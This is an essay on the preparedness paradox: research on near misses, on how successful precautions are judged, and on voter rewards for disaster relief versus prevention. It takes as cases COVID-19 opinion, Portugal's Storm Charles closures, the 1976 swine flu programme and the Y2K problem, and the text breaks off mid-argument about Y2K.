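A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but ended harmlessly by luck, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

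The same researchers had already shown the first half of this pattern. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that good fortune could lower people's sense of risk when it should not. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes one of the experiments. About 100 people, some of them MBA students, imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about the past, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, the studies found that near misses made both professional risk experts and members of the public less inclined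 to take precautions.

Three seasons without damage are only weak evidence that a house is safe. Suppose the buyer thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Three years without a flood would happen 73% of the time at the higher risk and 97% of the time at the lower one. Seeing three such years should therefore lower the buyer's estimate of the chance that the house has the 10% risk only from 50% to 43%. If storms also came close in those years, that is a reason to think storms are common there, which should make the buyer more careful.

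It is less clear how a lucky escape changes people's minds. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls an escape "resilient" if people take it to show that they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" if it reminds them how badly things could have gone. She thinks near misses change how dangerous the event feels but not how likely people think it is. If so, repeating the official probability of a flood will not help, because people can accept the figure and still feel safe. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) tested two other possible explanations in a hurricane experiment. A near miss without damage left participants' general appetite for risk unchanged but made them more optimistic, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. Participants did not relax in this way if the near miss came with vivid reminders of harm.

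Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and behaviour in real storms can differ. Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions to leave or stay.

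After a near miss, people mistake the luck that prevented a disaster for safety, whereas after successful prevention they overlook the response that prevented it. The experiments make it plausible that people would treat a contained epidemic as a disaster that did not occur, but they do not test this. Concluding that a disaster almost happened is right for a hurricane that turned aside at the last minute, but wrong for a virus that would have done little harm even without a response.

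### When the precaution works

Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021), in *If it works we didn’t need it*, tested how people judge preventive measures. They wrote two stories about disruptive measures and varied whether the measures worked. In one, a town with a damaged dam began a construction project that displaced half of its residents. In the other, a power company used rolling blackouts during the hottest weeks of the year to avoid starting wildfires. American participants, recruited online, rated each measure from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction"), once before they knew the outcome and once afterwards.

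The experiments were meant to decide between two accounts of how people imagine what might have happened, given that they can consider only a few of the endless possibilities. According to one, utility-weighted sampling, extreme outcomes come to mind far more often than their probability warrants. Someone thinking about a dam with a 5% chance of bursting would probably picture the flood and therefore find an expensive repair reasonable. According to the other, norm-weighted sampling, which Kominsky had helped to develop, people mostly imagine what is likely and good, or roughly what ought to happen. They would seldom picture the flood and would often consider the repair an overreaction.

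In the first experiment, with 320 participants, the average rating before the outcome was 76 for the dam project when the risk was low and 56 when it was high. For the power cuts, the averages were 71 and 62. These ratings count against utility-weighted sampling, which predicts that people will accept costly measures even against unlikely disasters. They support the rival account less strongly, because somebody who weighed the costs against the chances might also think it excessive to displace half a town because of a small risk. Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that their disasters may not have been extreme enough to test the utility-weighted account properly, and they did not vary the cost of the measures.

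The outcome also made a clear difference. In the second experiment, with 321 participants, the average rating was 56.9 when the measure had worked and 42.0 when the disaster had happened anyway. On average, participants judged successful measures slightly excessive and failed ones slightly inadequate. Whether the aim had been to prevent the disaster or only to limit the damage made no detectable difference.

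The ratings given beforehand complicate Kominsky and colleagues' conclusion that a successful intervention will probably look like an overreaction. Before anyone knew the outcome, participants already thought the measure somewhat excessive, with an average rating of 58.4 when the risk was high and 71.1 when it was low. Ratings after a success were no higher than either figure, so learning that the measure had worked did not make it look more excessive, though it did not fully change participants' minds either. The gap between success and failure arose mainly because a disaster made the same measure look inadequate.

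The gap is not necessarily irrational either, because a disaster that happens despite a precaution is evidence that the precaution was too weak. The stories had no objectively correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that 56.9 was too high. Its sample was also unusual, since for almost every person the researchers kept, they replaced another who had failed comprehension questions about the stories.

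In a third experiment, 481 participants first rated the same high-risk measures. Some then read what would have happened without the measure. Those told that the disaster would not have happened even without it moved their ratings an average of 4.8 points towards overreaction. Those told that things would have gone badly moved theirs 3.3 points the other way, a change small enough to be due to chance. The students who rated the $200 bet had also responded to what the alternative would have brought. Other participants read what the measure would achieve, and their ratings fell by about four points whether the news was good or bad.

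It did not seem to matter whether the alternative was believable. In one version, the sea god Poseidon rose from the water, stopped the dam from breaking and gave everyone free horses. Perhaps the participants accepted whatever they read about the story's world. If people are as easily satisfied outside the laboratory, a confident claim about what would have happened could influence them even if little evidence supports it.

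In the first experiment, participants saw a successful measure as less of an overreaction when the story explained how the measure had prevented harm. A health ministry might therefore do better to explain how a closure interrupted chains of infection than to publish only the number of lives saved. The researchers did not test whether such explanations affect what people do, including whether they comply with the next order.

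### Filling in the missing outcome

Outside an experiment, people have to work out the counterfactual themselves. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2021), in *How People Make Causal Judgments about Unprecedented Societal Events*, studied how they do this. In the study, 64 students read about an invented Pennsylvania town infested with poisonous insects. The town ordered an evacuation five days late because of a technical fault. The researchers made the graph of insect bites deliberately ambiguous by having the rise slow after the evacuation but not stop. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, whether an immediate evacuation would have led to noticeably fewer bites.

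Students who saw only this town's figures gave an average of 77. Most explained their view of the delay by saying that evacuations keep people away from insects, relying on what they already believed about how evacuations work. Other students also saw figures from towns that had evacuated at once. When these showed that two other Pennsylvanian towns had done just as badly, the average fell to 49.

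Comparison data changed people's minds, which is encouraging. But the graphs also included two Asian towns, whose figures always supported the opposite conclusion from those of the Pennsylvanian towns. Most students who used comparisons relied on the nearby towns, but a minority relied on the Asian ones and so drew the opposite conclusion from the same graphs. People disagreed in a similar way over whether to compare Germany with Britain or with Sweden.

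The students also assumed at first that the evacuation had worked. Kominsky's participants tended to think that the dam project and the power cuts were excessive. These findings are compatible, since a measure can be both effective and excessive, but they suggest that people do not dismiss every precaution by default. In Amemiya's story the harm had visibly occurred, so no mild outcome suggested that the insects were harmless.

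### Blame without a disaster

Officials have to consider whether they will be blamed for failing to prevent a disaster, as well as whether their measures will look excessive. McGraw and colleagues asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government, from 0 to 6, for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. The students later rated how likely each attack was, from 0 to 10, in a questionnaire that appeared to be unrelated. They thought a truck bomb was more likely than an attack with a hijacked airliner (4.7 against 3.7), but they would blame the government more for the airliner attack (3.5 against 2.9). Across students, blame and likelihood were almost unrelated. In later studies, emphasising how unlikely an attack had been did not reduce blame once people imagined it had happened.

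An official who expects to be judged in this way has a reason to guard against whatever the public would find most upsetting, even if it is very unlikely. This incentive encourages needless precautions before anyone knows the outcome. It may or may not also win public support for spending on prevention.

People can blame leaders even for disasters that never happened. Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*, ran two experiments with 1,927 Americans in total on "counterfactual catastrophes", disasters that could have happened under a leader but did not. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026) describes the procedure. Roughly equal numbers of Trump and Biden supporters considered six such catastrophes, including a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States and a COVID-19 pandemic that killed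 a third of the population. Some participants read that each catastrophe had almost happened and wrote down why. Others read that it had been far from happening and wrote down why it had not. Both groups then rated how much blame each president deserved, for example for "nearly allowing" the nuclear attack.

Participants assigned more blame when they had read that the catastrophe was close. This fits the near-miss research, in which people took a near miss more seriously if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The effect was stronger when participants judged the president they opposed. They also thought catastrophes had come closer to happening under that president, and blamed him more. Roese and colleagues suggest that people judging an opponent think more about how nearly the disaster happened and less about the fact that it did not.

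The researchers assigned participants to read either "close" or "distant", so the difference in blame is good evidence that the framing had an effect. They could not assign party loyalty, which comes with many other differences between people that might also affect blame. The phrase "nearly allowing" an attack in the question also implies that the president was partly at fault, so the experiments are better evidence of what raises or lowers blame than of how much blame people would assign unprompted.

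Partisanship affects how people imagine the alternative, as well as how they assign blame. In the four studies of *Polarized imagination*, 1,186 Democrats and Republicans tended to imagine things going better or worse depending on which suited their politics. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) gives an example from the pandemic. When researchers asked what the COVID-19 situation would have been like if Trump had won the 2020 election, Republicans tended to agree that it would be "a whole lot better" and Democrats that it would be "a whole lot worse". A government that defends its response by describing how close the country came to catastrophe may convince its supporters but give its opponents another reason to blame it.

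Praise followed a different pattern. According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers also asked how much praise each president deserved for catastrophes that had not happened, such as a cyberattack on American infrastructure. Participants gave no more praise to the president they supported than to the one they opposed. The question said only that the catastrophe "did not happen under the President's watch" and did not mention anything the president had done to prevent it, so participants had little reason to give credit. The result is therefore weak evidence that leaders get no credit for prevention.

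## Whether voters and governments reward prevention

Election results are better evidence of whether leaders get credit for prevention than answers to questions about imaginary catastrophes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in each American county with the county's vote in the next presidential election.

### Votes for relief and for preparedness

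Healy and Malhotra's data cover nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties and the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Each payment in the federal spending records has a programme code, which they used to separate relief from preparedness. Relief is money spent after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops or grants for clearing debris. Preparedness is money spent beforehand, for example on flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. They calculated each kind of spending per person over the three years before an election. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

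They then estimated how the vote share of the president's party changed with each kind of spending. In effect, they compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result there. The table shows what their estimates imply for a county where spending rises from $1 to $10 per person, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

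| Type of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| Relief for collective purposes | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |
| Preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |

Relief spending won votes, at about $27,000 each, but preparedness spending did not. The confidence interval for preparedness includes a small gain, but one much smaller than the estimated gain from relief. Some of the apparent effect of relief may be reverse causation, because governments also sent more relief to counties that already supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but that cannot capture everything a government knows about the mood of a county's voters.

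Voters' indifference matters more if preparedness prevents a lot of damage. Healy and Malhotra tested this by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending went with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million or so of spending (1%) went with about $49.4 million less damage, or $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle. Adding the benefits in later cycles, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

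The 95% interval for the 0.105% runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the total return could be anywhere between roughly $3 and $27, rather than exactly $15. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Like any estimate of harm averted, it depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, in this case that damage in counties with more preparedness spending would have followed the same course as elsewhere. Still, even $3 would be a good return, so these results suggest that elections encourage governments to spend too little on preparedness.

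### What voters say they want

Election results cannot confirm Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure", because people may want prevention without knowing whether the president provided any. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (*Journal of Politics*, 2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after concern about COVID-19 had faded.

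In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned the distinction, 30% of people brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, so the idea did not come only from the questions. Support for prevention fell somewhat after people read arguments for relief, but it stayed well above support for relief.

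In the part of the survey that most resembled an election, each person rated four versions of a governor running for re-election, who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. If spending had increased, people read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with increased prevention spending and by 1.5 points with increased relief spending.

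To check whether people vote this way, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. They found 12, and legislatures had put 11 of them on general election ballots. Voters passed nine of those 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such measures over a similar period. One more defeat would have put the pass rate for preparedness measures slightly below average.

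Some of these votes also came soon after a disaster. California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. Healy and Malhotra suspect that such concern fades quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levee and pump repairs as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, although the questions were not identical.

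Gilens and colleagues therefore have good evidence that Americans value prevention and prefer it to relief when asked to choose, but weaker evidence that voters reward it in practice. The survey defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents may have assumed that it works. No respondent read about a governor who had raised taxes for prevention and then seen no disaster, which is the situation in which the preparedness paradox would arise.

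People who favour prevention may also choose the wrong amount. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment with real payments in which participants assumed that expensive disasters have expensive solutions, even after the researchers told them otherwise. They failed to prevent smaller disasters and paid too much to prevent large ones when a cheap solution existed.

### Credit for something that did not happen

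On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok attributes the lack of reward to the prophet's paradox: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are ...". He notes that people blame the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, and asks how much credit the captain would have received for avoiding it. Citing Healy and Malhotra, he concludes that politicians have more to gain from dealing with emergencies than from avoiding them. The paradox concerns prophets who were right, but people also stop crediting prophets whose warnings were wrong, with good reason.

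*The Curse of Intangibility*, a working paper by Cherry and a colleague, rates policies by how easily people can observe their results and how easily they can attribute those results to a cause. Both are hard when a flood never happens, so the paper predicts that governments will spend too little on flood prevention, however good the return. This is better read as a hypothesis, since the paper calls for experiments to investigate it.

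Healy and Malhotra's data give this argument only partial support. If the main problem were that voters can't tell who deserves credit for a project, projects that began and ended within one presidential term should have won votes. These made up about 45% of preparedness spending and won no detectable support. Larger projects did no better than small ones, although size is a crude guide to what people notice, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage. Relief spending for collective purposes won no detectable votes either, even though some of it, such as clearing debris after a storm, is easy to see. Voters may be rewarding payments to individuals more than visible results. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them.

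The prophet's paradox also implies, more narrowly, that voters should give less credit for past preparedness where little damage followed than where a disaster showed its value. Healy and Malhotra estimated this difference to be close to zero, but this is a weak test because the party that paid for the preparedness might no longer have been in office.

Other evidence fits the argument better. Gilens and colleagues told people whether the governor had increased spending on prevention, and people responded favourably to an increase. They didn't have to notice the effort themselves or work out who was responsible. Something similar may have happened with Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating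 counties than elsewhere between the 1996 and 2000 elections. This is only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

After the attacks of September 2001, the American government invested heavily in protecting passenger jets, even though a prevented hijacking is as invisible as a prevented flood. Passengers could see the airport security checks, so people may support prevention when they can see the effort, even if they cannot see the harm it prevents.

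Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Such a legislator has little reason to publicise a new flood barrier, and voters who never hear of it cannot reward anyone for it. Tabarrok thinks similar incentives affected British pandemic planning, which the UK's COVID-19 inquiry found had focused on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread. The finding fits his explanation, but planners could have had other reasons, such as doubting that they could stop a pandemic.

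### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Governments also have to worry about warning too often, because people who have heard many false alarms may ignore the next warning. Tornadoes are a good way to study this because taking shelter cannot stop a tornado, so if none appears, the warning was a false alarm and not a success. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. About three in four American tornado warnings are false by this measure.

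*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. People in those areas may have ignored more warnings, but this is an inference, because casualty figures do not show how people responded.

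For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people about their behaviour within a month of a tornado warning. For every ten-point rise in a county's percentage of false alarms, the odds that a person had taken protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, and the ratings did not follow the true figures once the researchers allowed for other factors. If people didn't notice that warnings were often wrong, it is hard to explain the lower odds as a loss of faith in warnings. False alarms may affect people in ways they don't report, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other respect. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

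*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the American Southeast. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings.

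Even a real effect would be difficult to detect in these surveys because false alarm rates differed so little between counties. On average, 87% to 88% of warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms may do some harm, but it does not support the idea that people simply stop listening. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without warning reduced trust in the Weather Service.

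It is uncertain how far this applies to pandemics. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, while pandemic restrictions can last for months, so an unnecessary lockdown might damage trust much more than a tornado false alarm.

### American opinion on the COVID-19 response

People who think a government did too much may disagree with any of the estimates in the rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*. They may think the threat was unlikely (*p*) or mild (*L*), that the measures did little to reduce it (*e*), or that the measures cost too much (*C*). The preparedness paradox applies only when effective measures kept the harm small and people therefore conclude that the threat was minor. Someone who believes that COVID-19 was deadly but that schools stayed closed too long is judging the costs.

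*5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 9,593 American adults from October 2024. In it, 44% said the restrictions in their area had been about right, 38% said there should have been fewer and 18% said there should have been more. Separately, 54% said the news media had exaggerated the risks of COVID-19 at least slightly. So at least 16% thought the media had exaggerated the risks but did not say there should have been fewer restrictions. People who thought the media had exaggerated may still have considered COVID-19 a serious threat.

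More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, so people who thought the risks were exaggerated were not simply responding to a low death toll. Party loyalty mattered a great deal. Eight in ten Republicans said the media had exaggerated the risks, compared with three in ten Democrats, and 62% of Republicans wanted fewer restrictions, compared with 15% of Democrats.

The timing also suggests that the burden of the restrictions played a part. According to Tyson and colleagues, most people in both parties supported the restrictions at first, but opinion changed as the effects on the economy, schools and daily life continued. Two years into the pandemic, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the country had given too little priority to individual choice and to business.

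A YouGov survey of 1,134 adults in March 2025 found more support for particular measures. Majorities said it had been right to require distancing (70%), require masks indoors (68%) and close schools (60%). Fewer than half (47%) said it had been right to close non-essential businesses, while 34% said it had been wrong. These answers are compatible with the Pew results because YouGov asked about the early days of the pandemic. Someone can approve of closing schools in March 2020 and still think they should have reopened sooner.

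Americans' approval of the school closures rose from 51% in March 2024 to 60% a year later, and their approval of the business closures rose from 40% to 47%. Two surveys are not enough to establish a trend, but these show no sign of the fall in approval we would expect if the measures looked more excessive as the danger receded.

### Storm Charles

Portugal's government faced complaints of overreaction in November 2026 after preparing for a storm that it could not have weakened. The country closed its schools and non-essential public services on 11 November as Storm Charles arrived, but the storm passed without major damage, according to the Associated Press' *Portugal closes all schools and non-essential services* (2026). Forecasters had expected gusts of up to 140 km/h. Naharnet's *Portugal closes all schools and non-essential services ahead of major Atlantic storm* (2026) reported that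 no storm forecast in living memory had closed all of the country's roughly 8,000 schools.

Euronews' *Portogallo, tempesta Charles meno grave del previsto* (2026) reported that criticism of the cost had begun by the next day. In *Tempestade entre a prevenção e o custo de parar o país*, Ferreira and Pinto (2026) wrote that the measures had divided experts. Pande's opinion column *The Preparedness Paradox* (2026) presents the episode as an example of the paradox and adds that the opposition accused the government of overreacting at great expense.

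The label fits poorly because closing schools cannot weaken a storm the way a lockdown can shrink an epidemic. The precautions therefore do not explain why Charles was weaker than forecast. They could only have reduced the harm it did, for example by keeping people off the roads. Wind and rainfall records can show how severe the hazard was without an estimate of what the closures achieved. Critics who say the storm fell short of the forecast are right, but those who point only to the small amount of damage may be overlooking the effect of the precautions.

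It would be outcome bias to judge the government's decision by the storm's actual strength. According to Tavares-Teles (2026), in *Charles*, ministers had considered keeping schools open but imposed restrictions across the whole mainland because the storm was so unpredictable. They also had a political reason to be cautious. The government had faced criticism for responding slowly to a series of storms in January and February, according to The Straits Times' *Portugal cancels 200-plus flights, shuts schools as Storm Charles hits* (2026). To show that it overreacted in November, critics would need evidence that the forecasts available beforehand justified a more limited response, such as closing schools only in the areas at greatest risk.

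## Past alarms that ended with little harm

Critics of Portugal's storm closures had about a day's evidence, but researchers have had far longer to study four older alarms: the swine flu scare of 1976, the Year 2000 computer problem, the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the thinning of the ozone layer. All four threats did less harm than many people had feared, but for different reasons.

### Swine flu in 1976

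In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Many of the sick soldiers had a familiar strain of influenza, but by 13 February laboratories had found swine influenza in five samples, including one from a recruit who had died. The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to be immune to it. Army investigators tested stored blood from soldiers who had been in hospital and took samples from new recruits. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that they identified 13 patients with the virus and estimated that about 230 recruits had caught it.

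On 10 March a committee of vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the government commissioned. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo warning of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans". Five days after the meeting, the secretary was presenting a very deadly pandemic as certain, although few of the advisers expected anything as severe as 1918.

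President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population before the end of the year, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people before officials suspended it on 16 December. In that time doctors found one case of swine flu, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

The vaccine cannot have ended the Fort Dix outbreak. Gaydos and colleagues conclude that the virus disappeared in February, seven months before the campaign's first injections. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. Investigators took blood from 39 new recruits in late February and again five weeks later, and none of them had caught swine flu in between.

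The programme may have reached enough people to stop an epidemic if the virus had returned in the autumn. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* gives an R of 1.2 for Fort Dix. If people mix evenly and the vaccine always works, an epidemic with that R stops growing once 1 − 1/1.2, or 17%, of people are immune, and the programme reached about 19% of Americans. But neither Delaware, which vaccinated around 80% of its adults, nor New York City, which vaccinated close to 10%, had an outbreak. In January 1977 there was still no swine flu epidemic anywhere in the world, including in countries that had no such campaign.

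The national programme did not contain the outbreak, and what did is less clear. Nobody recognised the outbreak in time to impose a quarantine (The Pump Handle, 2009), but the army routinely kept new recruits in their company areas for two weeks and on the base for four, to limit respiratory illness. Gaydos and colleagues suggest that this limited contact may have helped, along with competition from the other influenza strain and some immunity among older people. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* cites another explanation, that the virus ran out of people to infect.

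Estimating the vaccine's own harm also required a counterfactual. On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. If a million people of that age received a harmless vaccine, 100 to 120 would still die within a day.

Vaccinated people did develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis, more often than unvaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess in 1976 at about ten cases per million vaccinations, or roughly 400 extra cases among 40 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths. The National Academies later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.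 The government paid more than $90 million in claims, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review*.

### Whether the swine flu decision was sound

The government chose its plan in March, when nobody could be sure that the virus had gone. At the death rate observed later, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. With only a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would still have saved lives on average if it could have prevented more than about 5,300 deaths in a pandemic, around 1% of the American toll in 1918. A reasonable official could therefore have preferred vaccinating everybody to doing nothing.

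But the government had other choices. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, wanted to know what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it. Only manufacture was urgent, because drug companies had to secure a supply of fertilised eggs. Sencer combined manufacture and mass vaccination into a single "go or no go" decision with a two-week deadline. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". They argue that the government should have ordered the vaccine and waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it.

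The main argument against waiting was that vaccination could then come too late. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop after a shot, and CDC staff thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Another argument was political. One official warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat unused, the public would hear that "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

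Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing. The programme's record casts some doubt on this. It vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, one of its busiest, and at that pace it would have needed 33 weeks to reach the whole population. Officials and the public would probably have moved faster during an epidemic, but nobody knows by how much.

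In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they had led. They note that in 1918 influenza broke out at an army camp in April but did not cause widespread outbreaks until late summer, so a few quiet months after the Fort Dix outbreak were not very reassuring. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

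Neustadt and Fineberg's best criticism is about how officials dealt with uncertainty. They wrote after the programme had failed, which could have made them harsher, but this criticism would apply even if the pandemic had come. Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision to Neustadt and Fineberg as a grid of four possibilities, in which public health suffered only if a pandemic arrived and there was no programme. That amounts to setting *C* at zero in the rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*. Officials had also told Ford only that the probability was "unknown", so he had no figure to lower as months passed without a case.

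### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save scarce computer memory. In 1999, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would correctly give the age of someone born in 1925 as 99 − 25, or 74. In 2000, it would give 0 − 25, or −25. Some programs would stop at the negative number, while others would continue with a wrong answer. A program sorting payments by date would put one from 2000 before one from 1999.

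Failures and tests before 2000 showed that the fault was real. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, Peter de Jager, who wrote an influential warning in 1993, recalls that an IBM office system malfunctioned on 1 January 1990 because it stored only the last digit of the year. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* describes a test in which an American missile warning system malfunctioned after testers moved its clocks forward to 2000.

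To repair a program, programmers had to find its dates and either expand the years to four digits or add a rule for reading numbers such as 00 as years after 1999. If the fault was built into a device, the owner might have to replace the hardware. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion, the figure in The Conversation, to as much as $500 billion.

In television reports from 1998 collected by Retro Report, a Senate panel warned that Y2K power failures could hit up to 40% of the country, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the risk of a global recession at 40%. But *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, described most of the documented American faults as minor, localised and short-lived. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* lists some of the more serious faults. Computers that processed spy satellite images broke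 down, some credit cards charged customers several times for one purchase, and Japanese nuclear plants had glitches that did not affect safety.

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His view is not hindsight, since he had said in Australian newspapers before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that places which prepared little had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared. A presidential council said the lack of reported trouble among them was because firms tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Quiggin replies that these firms had successfully used "fix on failure", the cheaper strategy he recommends for most systems.

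One answer to Quiggin is that the countries that spent little also depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* says this of developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe, and adds that people there were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is plausible for countries with few computers, but much less so for Italy, where computers were everywhere. Quiggin also argues that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to contain two-digit dates. At least one country, the Gambia, seems to be an exception to the pattern. It had major problems on the night, according to Rankin in *Rankin On Thursday*, but a single country mentioned in an opinion column is thin evidence.

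The other answer is that countries that spent little benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The Conversation points to software patches, which a company can write once and send to customers around the world. Quiggin objects that this contradicts the official claim that every organisation had to check its own devices in detail. He asks why Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion if Italy could rely on other people's repairs.

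This is a good objection to Australia's spending, but it does not show that the threat was imaginary. Italy did repair critical systems, and its experience suggests that a country could do that, fix other faults as they appeared and save a lot of money. But comparing countries is a poor way to estimate what would have happened if software companies and large organisations everywhere had left their programs alone, because the repairs made in one country also protected others.

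Quiggin's other main argument is based on what happened in 1999. Programs that look ahead, such as those for budgets and accounts, had to handle the year 2000 early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999 and 65% in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin reasons that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

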